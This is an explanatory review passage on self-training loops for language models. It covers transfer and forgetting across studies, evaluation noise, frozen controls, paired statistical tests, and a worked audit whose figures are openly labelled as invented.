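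On new items of the same kind, every combination of model and method improved on its first-round score. The gains were 3.7 to 8.8 points on CommonsenseQA, 2.7 to 12.3 on GSM8K, 0.4 to 6.7 on MATH and 0.4 to 4.6 on MBPP. These gains are slightly overstated because they use the best round in each run. Scores usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B rose from 61.8% after the first round to 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with preference training and 72.8% by alternating the two.

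Wu and colleagues also measured how much Mistral's 50 answers to each problem varied in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in equations. If 50 solutions contain 150 equations, 60 of them distinct, the equation score is 0.4. All three measures fell over the rounds, for both correct and incorrect answers and with every update method. Given up to 64 tries, the first-round model could solve nearly all the problems that later models had newly solved, which is consistent with sharpening.

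To test transfer, the researchers took the Mistral models they had trained on GSM8K and gave them the algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds with fine-tuning and with alternation, although both had raised GSM8K scores. With preference training, it rose. The researchers nevertheless concluded that preference training had improved easy problems at the expense of hard ones, because of the measure

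disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1,

which increased with all three methods.

Disparity can increase even when the model improves on both easy and hard problems. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 8% to 9% on the hardest, level 5, disparity increases from 0.80 to 0.82. The increase shows that accuracy rose proportionally more on easy problems than on hard ones, or fell proportionally less. Only the level 5 scores can show whether the model got worse at hard problems.

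When Wu and colleagues repeated the alternating method on Llama-2-70B, training on GSM8K improved its results on MATH, the reverse of what they had found with Mistral. They suggest that transfer emerges as models grow. But they also trained the larger model differently, using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This usually changes a model less than full training does, so the training method, rather than the model's size, may explain the better transfer.

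The comparison starts from a model already trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions, so it shows how the later rounds of training on self-generated solutions affected algebra performance. It doesn't show whether the final model was worse at algebra than the original Mistral.

### Losses on simpler word problems

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, report losses on tasks much closer to the training data. They trained models in a loop modelled on STaR, using problems from GSM8K and MATH, then tested them on other benchmarks. Three of these, SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS, consist mostly of word problems simpler than GSM8K's. The others include MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, and the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. The last column shows the effect of model merging, their proposed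 remedy.

| Model | Test | Before | After one round | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 55.1% | 53.4% | 61.2% |
| | MAWPS | 90.8% | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | SVAMP | 39.6% | 30.1% | 38.0% |
| | ASDiv | 51.9% | 42.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | SVAMP | 77.7% | 59.0% | 69.2% |
| | ASDiv | 82.8% | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| | MathQA | 62.5% | 24.9% | 57.3% |
| | MMLU science and mathematics | 53.6% | 40.1% | 52.6% |
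| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | SVAMP | 7.3% | 35.8% | 5.9% |
| | ASDiv | 8.7% | 51.4% | 3.7% |

Llama-2-7B is the clearest example of a narrow gain. In the first round, it gained 9.3 points on GSM8K but lost 11.5 on MAWPS. Llama-3-8B and the larger Qwen model got worse even on GSM8K, so their training went badly.

In the first round, Llama-2-7B and the two Qwen models also lost 15.6 to 25.0 points on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

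Some of these losses probably reflect the form of the answers. Before training, the smallest Qwen model scored only 7.3% on SVAMP but solved over 30% of GSM8K, which is harder, so it seems unlikely that the arithmetic was too difficult for it. The larger Qwen model fell to 12.8% on MathQA in the third round. MathQA questions have five options, so a model that had only become worse at mathematics should still score about 20% by guessing. The score could easily fall below that if the model had stopped choosing among the options after training on problems without any.

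### Layers and merged weights

Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to memorization, and looked for a cause in the model's layers, the successive stages of computation that each token passes through. They estimated the importance of each layer by adding up, over all its weights W,

|∂L/∂W × W|,

where L is the model's error on a set of texts. Each term approximates how much the error would change if that weight became zero.

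In a Qwen mathematics model, the early and late layers mattered most on MATH problems, while the middle layers mattered most on ordinary books. Self-training changed the middle layers most, whereas the Qwen team's mathematics training, on 700 billion tokens of real data, had mainly changed the early and late ones. The researchers infer that self-training hardly changes the layers that reasoning depends on, and that the middle layers memorize the training data instead.

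The evidence that a mismatch between layers is the main problem is weak. During self-training, the layers changed by about 3.2 to 3.8 on the researchers' scale, so the middle layers changed at most about a fifth more than the rest. Training on 7,500 human-written MATH solutions produced a similar pattern, although the early and late layers changed somewhat more than with the model's own solutions. The researchers also tried a version of merging that accounts for each layer's importance. If the mismatch were the main problem, this should have worked better than treating all layers alike, but it did about equally well on GSM8K and MATH, and worse on the SAT questions and MAWPS.

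Merging averages the parameters of the original and trained models, so a parameter that is 0.20 in the original and 0.26 after training becomes 0.23. Before averaging, the full method also discards a random share of the changes and scales up the rest to compensate. The next round trains the merged model, then merges the result with the original model again.

For Llama-2-7B, merging recovered 83% of the loss on SVAMP and 92% on ASDiv. For the larger Qwen model, it recovered about 90% of the losses on the two multiple-choice tests, but only 55% on SVAMP and 38% on ASDiv. After three rounds, that model was still 13 points below its original score on SVAMP and 9 below on ASDiv. Merging can also raise the score on the trained benchmark, as it did for Llama-3-8B.

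For the smallest model, merging removed the large gains on SVAMP and ASDiv. This makes sense if merging restores the original model's behavior, whether or not that behavior suited the test. The paper's figures for MAWPS are inconsistent. It reports the larger Qwen model's merged score as 89.4% in one place and 24.5% in another. The lower figure matches the result of a separate experiment with solutions from a stronger model.

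A recovery after merging does not show that the trained model still had the ability, because merging reintroduces the original weights. Giving the trained model a few worked examples in the new benchmark's format would be a better test. If its score recovered, most of the loss would have come from how the model had learned to respond rather than from lost ability.

### A loop that starts from topic names

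*On-Policy Self-Training* (October 2026) gives the most detailed results for other subjects. The loop starts with nothing but topic names, such as "college mathematics" or "rate, time, and distance word problems". It uses two versions of a Gemma 4 model from Google: a student, which trains directly, and a teacher, which is the slowly updated average of the student. A round works like this:

1. The teacher writes a problem on one of the topics, together with a solution and an answer.
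2. It solves the problem again without seeing that solution, and then solves a paraphrase of it. The problem stays only if all three answers agree.
3. The student answers the problem several times. If every answer agrees with the teacher's, the problem is too easy to be useful and is dropped.
4. The student writes a solution from the question alone. At each token, the teacher, which can also see the stored solution and answer, calculates its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

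The student therefore never has to copy the stored answer, which only influences the teacher's predictions. The researchers evaluate the teacher as the final model.

They first trained a separate model for each of four benchmarks, using topics chosen to match that benchmark. The four were MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA and HellaSwag, in which the model picks which of four endings best continues a short description. The table shows the results of this targeted training for the smaller model, E2B, and the larger one, E4B, with and without written reasoning.

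| Targeted benchmark | E2B before | E2B after | E4B before | E4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no written reasoning | 37.5% | 47.7% | 54.3% | 61.9% |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 69.9% | 71.1% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| HellaSwag, no written reasoning | 48.7% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 58.2% |
| HellaSwag, with reasoning | 63.1% | 65.6% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| GPQA, no written reasoning | 28.8% | 32.8% | 30.3% | 36.4% |
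| GPQA, with reasoning | 27.8% | 34.3% | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 72.7% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 93.0% |

The largest gain, 10.2 points on MMLU, is for answers without written reasoning. Even before this training, letting the model reason first raises its score by 32.4 points, and training then adds only 1.2 more. Much of the 10.2-point gain is therefore an improvement at answering immediately, which matters less to anyone who can let the model reason. The gains of more than eight points on GSM8K are more impressive because the model could already write out its reasoning there.

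The MMLU result comes from seven rounds, the best of the settings tried. Three rounds gave 43.1%, and both 12 and 20 rounds gave 46.2%. More rounds helped up to a point, and continuing well past it lowered the score only slightly.

The researchers then trained E2B on topics from several benchmarks at once and tested it on four benchmarks that none of the topics targeted. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and in Winogrande the model chooses which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. Each column after the first two shows results for a model trained on a different combination of topics.

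| Untargeted benchmark | Before | MMLU and HellaSwag | HellaSwag and GSM8K | MMLU and GSM8K | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 28.8% | 30.3% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 29.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.1% | 44.9% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 45.3% |
| MATH-500 | 56.5% | 48.0% | 55.8% | 64.1% | 51.6% |
| Winogrande | 50.0% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 52.7% | 51.2% |
| Average | 43.6% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 44.4% |

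With all three sets of topics, the average score rose by 7.6 points on the targeted benchmarks and by 0.8 on the untargeted ones. The untargeted average includes a gain of 6.2 points on ARC-Challenge and a loss of 4.9 on MATH-500. MATH-500 scores fell with three of the four combinations, although the researchers describe performance outside the trained domains as stable or improving.

ARC-Challenge is fairly close to the training data, since MMLU also contains multiple-choice science questions. MATH-500 covers the same subject as GSM8K but is harder, so the loss there is surprising for a model that had practised word problems. All three combinations that included HellaSwag topics lowered the MATH-500 score, while the one without them raised it by 7.6 points. Practice on everyday descriptions may interfere with mathematics. Chance can't be ruled out, though, because the researchers report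 the variation between training runs only for the targeted benchmarks.

The other two tests provide little evidence. On GPQA, the half-point gain with all three sets of topics is one question out of 198. On Winogrande, the base model scored 50.0%, the same as guessing between two options, so it had shown no ability that training could destroy. The rise to 51.2% is weak evidence that it gained any. The study therefore has no good test of an unrelated skill.

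### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between these studies is the breadth of their training data. Wu and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, while some of the models in *On-Policy Self-Training* were trained on topics from several. The results in *On-Policy Self-Training* also allow a cleaner test of transfer, by comparing a model trained on a benchmark's own topics with one trained on topics from the other two benchmarks.

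| Benchmark | Gain from its own topics | Gain from the other two sets of topics |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10.2 points | 5.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 7.5 points | 2.1 points |
| GSM8K | 8.2 points | 1.6 points |

Scores on all three benchmarks rose without practice on their own topics, but only a fifth to a half as much as with it. Some of this shared gain may come from the procedure itself. The MMLU score still rose by 3.1 points when the teacher had no stored solution or answer, and by 2.7 when it had a solution to a different problem on the same topic. Absolute Zero's training on coding tasks also transferred to mathematics, although the size of that effect is uncertain.

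The way the solutions are written could matter as well as their subject. *ReGenesis* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) observes that methods such as STaR transfer poorly, and suggests that their reasoning paths are too specific to the task. In its method, the model adapts general reasoning guidelines to the problem, turns the result into an outline, and writes the full solution from that outline. A guideline might be to break a problem into smaller parts, which for Natalia's clips would mean finding each month's sales before adding them.

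On six tasks outside the training domains, the earlier methods lost about 4.6% on average, while *ReGenesis* gained about 6.1%. This supports the idea that general reasoning paths transfer better. However, solutions written from an outline may also be longer or organised differently, so the generality of the guidelines may not be the reason.

The update method matters too. With the same data and filter, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced accuracy in algebra, while preference training increased it. *RL's Razor* likewise found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. *On-Policy Self-Training* switched off the filters and made 75% of the stored answers wrong. Fine-tuning on the stored answers then reduced the MMLU score from 37.5% to 33.1%, while the paper's own method raised it to 40.8%. Its method scored about the same, 40.6%,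 when the teacher saw no stored solutions or answers, so the teacher had apparently learned to ignore the bad hints. The paper did not test fine-tuning on the untargeted benchmarks, so its results do not show which method better protects other abilities.

Another likely factor is how far training moves a model from its starting point. Yuan and colleagues varied this distance directly by merging the trained model with the original in different proportions. They used Llama-2-7B, trained on solutions from a stronger model instead of its own.

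| Weight on the trained model | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 48.3% | 57.2% |

GSM8K scores kept improving as the merged model moved closer to the trained one, but MAWPS scores peaked about halfway. A developer who checked only GSM8K would have moved too far from the base model to get the best MAWPS score. Restarting from the base model each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, is another way to limit how far the trained model moves from it.

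The choice of test can decide whether a study finds a gain, a loss or no change. If a model already scores close to chance, a loss can't show. If the answer format changes between training and testing, the score can fall even though the model still has the skill. *On-Policy Self-Training* largely avoids this format problem. When the model answers without written reasoning, the scoring program compares the probabilities of the answer options, so the model doesn't have to format an answer. When the model writes out its reasoning, the paper reports that the program could read every answer, both before and after training. The fall on MATH-500 is therefore unlikely to be a formatting error, but formatting may explain much of the loss that Yuan and colleagues found on MathQA.

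## Measurement noise, and a worked audit of a rise from 30% to 75%

*On-Policy Self-Training* reported a half-point gain on GPQA, which is a difference of one question. Judging whether a change that small is meaningful requires knowing how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed. Researchers can calculate part of this variation from the number of test items. They can measure the rest with a frozen control, a copy of the model that gets no further training and that they test repeatedly in the same way as the trained one.

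### Error bars for scores and gains

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its designers might have asked. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the chance variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. On GPQA's 198 questions, a score of 28.8% has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its interval runs from about 22.5% to 35%. For the difference between two scores from separate sets of questions, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

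A paired test is more sensitive when both models answer the same questions, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. It uses only the questions on which the two models differ. If the new model gains g of n questions and loses l, then

SE of the difference = √([(g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²] / n).

Suppose training raises a model's score from 300 to 320 right answers out of 500, because it gets 50 questions right that it previously missed and misses 30 that it previously got right. The unpaired formula gives this 4-point gain a margin of error of 6.0 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The paired formula gives a margin of 3.5 points, so the interval excludes zero.

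Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, and data noise arises because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. For typical pairs of models that score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired test with one answer per question. A paired test, which compares the two models question by question, lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging several answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

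Testing a model again on the same questions doesn't reveal data noise. Suppose two models that never vary their answers get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Every retest will give the same two scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. For the same reason, a score that rises smoothly from round to round on one test doesn't rule out data noise.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for this grouping raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Schröder's Lua exams had a similar problem, since many programs came from the same template. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing from the same year found that typical evaluations report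 standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Miller also calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, if the model's answers to each question do not vary. When they do vary, a test of 198 questions with one answer each can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Averaging ten answers per question lowers that threshold to 7.5 points. Many of the gains and losses that researchers report for these loops are smaller.

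### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Some researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a test. At the normal temperature, averaging many answers can reduce the variance per question from 1/4 to 1/12. At temperature zero, the model is always right or always wrong on each question, so the variance stays at 1/4 however many times the test is repeated.

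Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same output every time either. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order can change the last digits of a sum. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), says batch sizes vary mainly because server load varies.

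*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by itself and in four batches. Three of the batches gave the same output as the prompt alone, but in a batch of eight copies the output differed from token 58 onward. One prompt can't show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Accuracy hardly varied when the researchers used more precise arithmetic.

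### An untrained model that appeared to learn

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured what this noise does to claims about self-improvement. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, with 256 problems per round, and put a frozen control through the same tests. They compared four kinds of training:

- fine-tuning on the model's own solutions that reached the known answer, as in STaR
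- fine-tuning on the model's own solutions that agreed with its majority vote
- reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward
- distillation on correct solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI

The researchers included distillation, which does not train a model on its own output, to check that their tests could detect improvement on problems the base model rarely solved.

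They used 200 problems from MATH-500, the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, and 1,163 other MATH problems that the base model solved about half the time. At each checkpoint, the model wrote 128 answers to every problem, plus one at temperature zero.

A simple way to see what training changed is to compare the model's one temperature-zero answer to each problem before and after training, and count the problems gained and lost. By this count, the frozen control gained 6 problems and lost 9 on MATH-500, although it was not trained. Researchers who saw the same result for a trained model might have concluded that training did more harm than good.

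The 128 sampled answers show how misleading the single ones were. On one "lost" problem, the model was right 89.8% of the time in both evaluations. On one "learned" problem, its success rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%. In a geometry problem, the two answers were identical for 1,523 characters before one reached the correct result, 180, and the other reached 120. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time instead of 64 at once, the number of problems with a changed verdict fell from 16 to 4 out of 200, so batching caused most of the changes but not all.

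To fix this, they base each verdict on all 128 answers. A problem becomes solved when its success rate is at least 59% and unsolved when it is below 41%. Between those limits, it keeps its previous status. The limits are two standard errors on each side of one half, or 0.5 ± 2√(1/(4 × 128)). Under this rule, the frozen control learned no problems and lost one.

Noise also affects claims that a model can solve problems it never solved before. On AIME, the frozen control failed 25 problems on all of its first 128 tries at each. When the researchers tested it again, without any training, it solved 7 of the 25 exactly once in 128 tries each, an apparent expansion rate of 28%.

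A small but steady success rate can produce this result. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Even then, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 tries.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the same rule for MATH-Beyond, with 1,024 tries instead of 128. The expansion rates of 5.2% to 9.6% for ProRL and DeepScaleR may therefore include lucky successes, and only a frozen control on the same problems could show how many. Chance is much less likely to explain the distilled models' rates of 59% and 66%, although we can't infer the size of the error on MATH-Beyond from the AIME result.

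### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

Requiring two right answers instead of one would have removed all seven false expansions. Xu and colleagues also measured the untrained model at the start of every training run, and their eleven AIME baselines gave 110 ordered before-and-after comparisons with no training in between. In these comparisons, an average of 5.8% of unsolved problems still passed the stricter rule, and 13.6% did in the worst one. Majority-vote training on the AIME questions themselves had produced a rate of 4.8%, no better than the average without training.

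They therefore replaced the threshold with a statistical test for each problem. They pooled the eleven baselines, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and used Fisher's exact test to compare the pooled success rate with the rate in the trained model's 128 answers. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If training made no difference, the two successes could fall anywhere among the 1,536 answers. The chance that both belong to the trained model is

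(128 / 1,536) × (127 / 1,535) ≈ 0.7%.

A single success would belong to the trained model 8.3% of the time, so it is weak evidence.

Running 60 such tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers adjusted the required level of evidence to keep the expected share of false alarms among the detected improvements at 5%. To check the procedure, they treated each baseline as if it came from a trained model and compared it with the others. None of the eleven comparisons showed an improvement.

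The table shows how many AIME problems improved under this test after each kind of training. The last three columns group the problems by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 tries.

| Training | Change in accuracy | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, run 1 | +3.3 points | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, run 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
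| Majority vote, run 3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Known answers | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning on the vote | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation, run 1 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Distillation, run 2 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Distillation, run 3 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

Of the 22 problems that the base model rarely or never solved, each distillation run improved performance on 8 to 11, and each self-training run on 0 to 2. The difference remained under stricter corrections for multiple tests. This is good evidence that, in this experiment, the model learned something from the larger model's solutions that it did not learn from its own.

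The evidence about problems the base model never solved is inconclusive. On these ten problems, Xu and colleagues count five improved problems for distillation across its runs and two for self-training, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.35). They also report that no self-training run got more than one of 128 answers right on any of these problems. But the test for improvement requires at least two right answers, so this conflicts with the two self-training improvements listed in their table.

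Distillation also raised accuracy far more overall, but a regression suggests that this general improvement doesn't fully explain its gains on rare problems. Relative to training on known answers, distillation multiplied the odds of solving rare problems by a further factor of about 6.8, beyond its general effect. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that uniform improvement explains the self-training results looks too strong, because training on known answers also helped rare problems more than others in the same regression. Some of that extra gain, though, may come from selecting problems with unusually low baseline counts.

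The training problems were much easier than AIME, and the model produced correct solutions to about 90% of them. Training a model mostly on problems it can already solve is unlikely to teach it to solve much harder ones. The experiment also used only one model, three rounds and low-rank adaptation, so it does not show what longer or harder self-training could do.

### Real losses, and differences between training runs

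On the 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the losses were much larger than noise could explain.

| Training | Learned | Lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 149 | 106 | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Frozen control (median) | 10 | 8 | – | – |

The control figures come from sequences of four evaluations, to match the four checkpoints of each training run. Comparing just two evaluations gave only 4 problems learned and 5 lost, which would have understated the noise. Across all 20 ordered pairs of evaluations of the frozen model, no problem's success rate changed by more than 23.4 percentage points. More than half of the losses after training were larger than that.

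One lost problem is to subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones in the binary form of 199. The base model answered correctly in 104 of 128 tries, but in only 8 after majority-vote training. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the trained model still converts 199 to 11000111, but counts six ones instead of five. The wrong count had become its usual answer, so another round of voting would reward it.

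The researchers chose problems near the 50% mark because a small change in ability can move them across it, so these counts do not measure how much a model forgets in general. By contrast, the base model reliably solved only eight AIME problems, so almost no losses were possible there.

Cut-off answers may partly explain why distillation seemed to do the most damage, with 177 problems lost on the same set. The trained model had picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after the first round. Among the answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5% over the three rounds. This probably overstates the improvement, because shorter answers tend to belong to easier problems, but it shows why researchers should record how many answers are cut off.

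Repeating the training with the same method gave different results. On 175 of these problems, majority-vote training changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs, while training on known answers changed it by +5.6, +5.6 and +6.9. Error bars calculated from one run's test results do not include this variation, so they can be accurate for one trained model but of little use for judging the method.

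Reinforcement learning on the vote was even less predictable. On the harder training problems, all three runs ended in endless repetition, after one, two and three rounds. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the final collapse. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, too, the training signal looked good while the model got worse.

Tests on other tasks were also noisy. Xu and colleagues tested the same saved models three times on 200 questions from a corrected version of MMLU. The apparent gain from majority-vote training was 10.6 points the first time, then 2.0 and 1.5, so a researcher who ran only the first test could have reported substantial transfer.

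### A worked audit

Suppose a developer reports that training a model in a loop on its own output raised its pass@1 from 30% to 75% on a public mathematics test with 200 items. An auditor retests the original and trained models, using one answer per item. All figures in the audit are invented, except where the text refers to a published experiment.

| Comparison | Items | Before | After | Change in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
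|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test, developer's prompt | 200 | 30% | 75% | +45 | 4.5 | 36 to 54 |
| Public test, fair prompt | 200 | 42% | 75% | +33 | 4.6 | 24 to 42 |
| Fresh test | 1,000 | 41% | 65% | +24 | 2.2 | 20 to 28 |
| Another mathematics benchmark | 500 | 35% | 43% | +8 | 3.1 | 2 to 14 |
| Unrelated benchmark | 500 | 60% | 58% | −2 | 3.1 | −8 to 4 |
| Fresh test, single run on matched data against the loop | 1,000 | 62% | 65% | +3 | 2.2 | −1 to 7 |

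The standard errors are unpaired. In the last row, "before" is the model trained once and "after" is the model from the loop.

The reported gain of 45 points, give or take about 9, is ten standard errors, so the choice of questions and random variation in individual answers cannot explain it. Even if the 200 items were really 50 groups of four near-identical questions, the margin of error would at most double, to about 17 points. However, a narrow margin of error does not show what caused the gain.

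**A fair prompt.** The auditor tries several prompts on a separate set of problems and chooses the best one for each model. The base model now scores 42%, while the trained model stays at 75%. With a better prompt, the base model could already earn about 12 of the 45 points, plus or minus 9. This leaves a gain of 33 points on the public test.

The auditor commissions 1,000 new problems of the same kind and reuses the fair prompts. The gain is now 24 points, give or take 4, and none of it can come from remembered test items. This is the best estimate of how much the model has improved at the task it practised.

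The trained model scored 10 points lower on the fresh test than on the public one, with a margin of 7, while the base model's score hardly changed. To judge whether the gain shrank, the auditor needs to compare the gain of 33 points on the public test with the gain of 24 on the fresh one. The difference of 9 points has a standard error of √(4.6² + 2.2²), or 5.1, which gives a margin of 10, so it is too uncertain to interpret. If the difference is real, leaked questions could explain it, but so could the developer's choice of the best round by its score on the public test. Contamination checks on the base model could help to separate these explanations.

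The 8-point gain on another mathematics benchmark suggests some transfer, but the auditor has made six comparisons. If each has a 5% risk of a false positive and they are independent, the risk of at least one false positive is about 26%. A simple correction for multiple comparisons widens the margin of error from 6.0 to 8.1 points, so the interval around the 8-point gain includes zero.

Pairing recovers the lost precision. Suppose the trained model correctly answers 80 of the 500 questions that the original model missed, and misses 40 that the original answered correctly. The gain is 8 points with a paired standard error of 2.2, and even with the correction the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. This supports a real but modest gain, about a third as large as the one on the fresh test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes,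 2026) recommends using pairing and a correction together when comparing several models.

The 2-point fall on the unrelated benchmark is too small to interpret, because the paired margin of error is 3.7 points. After training, 40 of the model's answers changed from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. When the auditor retested the base model without training it, 43 changed from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong, so individual changes in the trained model's answers are not evidence of forgetting. The result doesn't prove that the model's other skills are intact either, since the interval includes a loss of almost 6 points.

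The auditor's control, a single training run on matched data, scores 62% on the fresh test, a gain of 21 points compared with the loop's 24. The remaining 3 points are the only possible evidence here that repetition helped, and their margin of error is 4.2 points. If the loop's model correctly answered 150 questions that the control missed, and missed 120 that the control answered correctly, comparing the models question by question would reduce the margin to 3.2 points, which is still too wide to exclude zero.

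By Miller's formula, with the same rate of disagreement, the test would need about 2,300 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Even a test that large would compare only one run of each procedure. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, majority-vote runs with identical settings differed by almost 7 points. The auditor would have to repeat both the loop and the single run several times before attributing the 3 points to the loop. Schröder's matched-data control left a similar uncertainty in an actual experiment.

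The developer can fairly claim a gain of about 24 points on new problems of the trained kind and a smaller gain on another mathematics test. The audit hasn't shown that repeated rounds beat a single larger one, or that the trained model can solve problems the base model never could. To test for new ability, the auditor would need to sample many answers to each fresh problem from both models, as in the earlier pass@k example. A run that keeps answers at random would show how much of the 24 points depends on the filter.

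### What the checks cost

Some of these checks need no new experiments if researchers keep the results for each question. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates paired tests and grouped standard errors from the output of common evaluation programs. Other checks need more computing. Xu and colleagues spent $3,171, including $340 on frozen controls and $282 on four extra training runs with new seeds. Most of the money went to sampling, because 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems at four checkpoints come to about 600,000 answers per method. These costs are for an 8-billion-parameter model and would be much higher for a large one.

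| Check | What it can rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors and paired tests | A gain due to the choice of questions or lucky answers | Almost nothing, if results for each question exist |
| Frozen control | Gains and losses on single problems that occur without training | Repeated sampling from the base model; several repeats for rare events |
| Several training seeds | A result that depends on one lucky run | A full repeat of the loop for each seed |
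| Fair prompts, a tolerant answer parser and a record of cut-off answers | Gains from a weak baseline and losses from format or length | A few extra evaluations |
| Fresh test items | Recall of leaked items and tuning to the public test | Writing and checking new problems; little for tasks that a program can generate |
| Random filter | The claim that selecting correct answers caused the whole gain, if random selection also helps | One more training run per seed |
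| Many answers per problem, with a pooled baseline | Mistaking more reliable answers for new ability | Often 100 or more times the usual sampling |
| Other benchmarks, near and far | A claim of broad improvement based on one task, and large unnoticed losses | More evaluations, with around 1,000 questions each to detect small changes |
| Matched-data control | Crediting repetition with a gain that comes from more data | One full training run per seed, plus the cost of generating the data |
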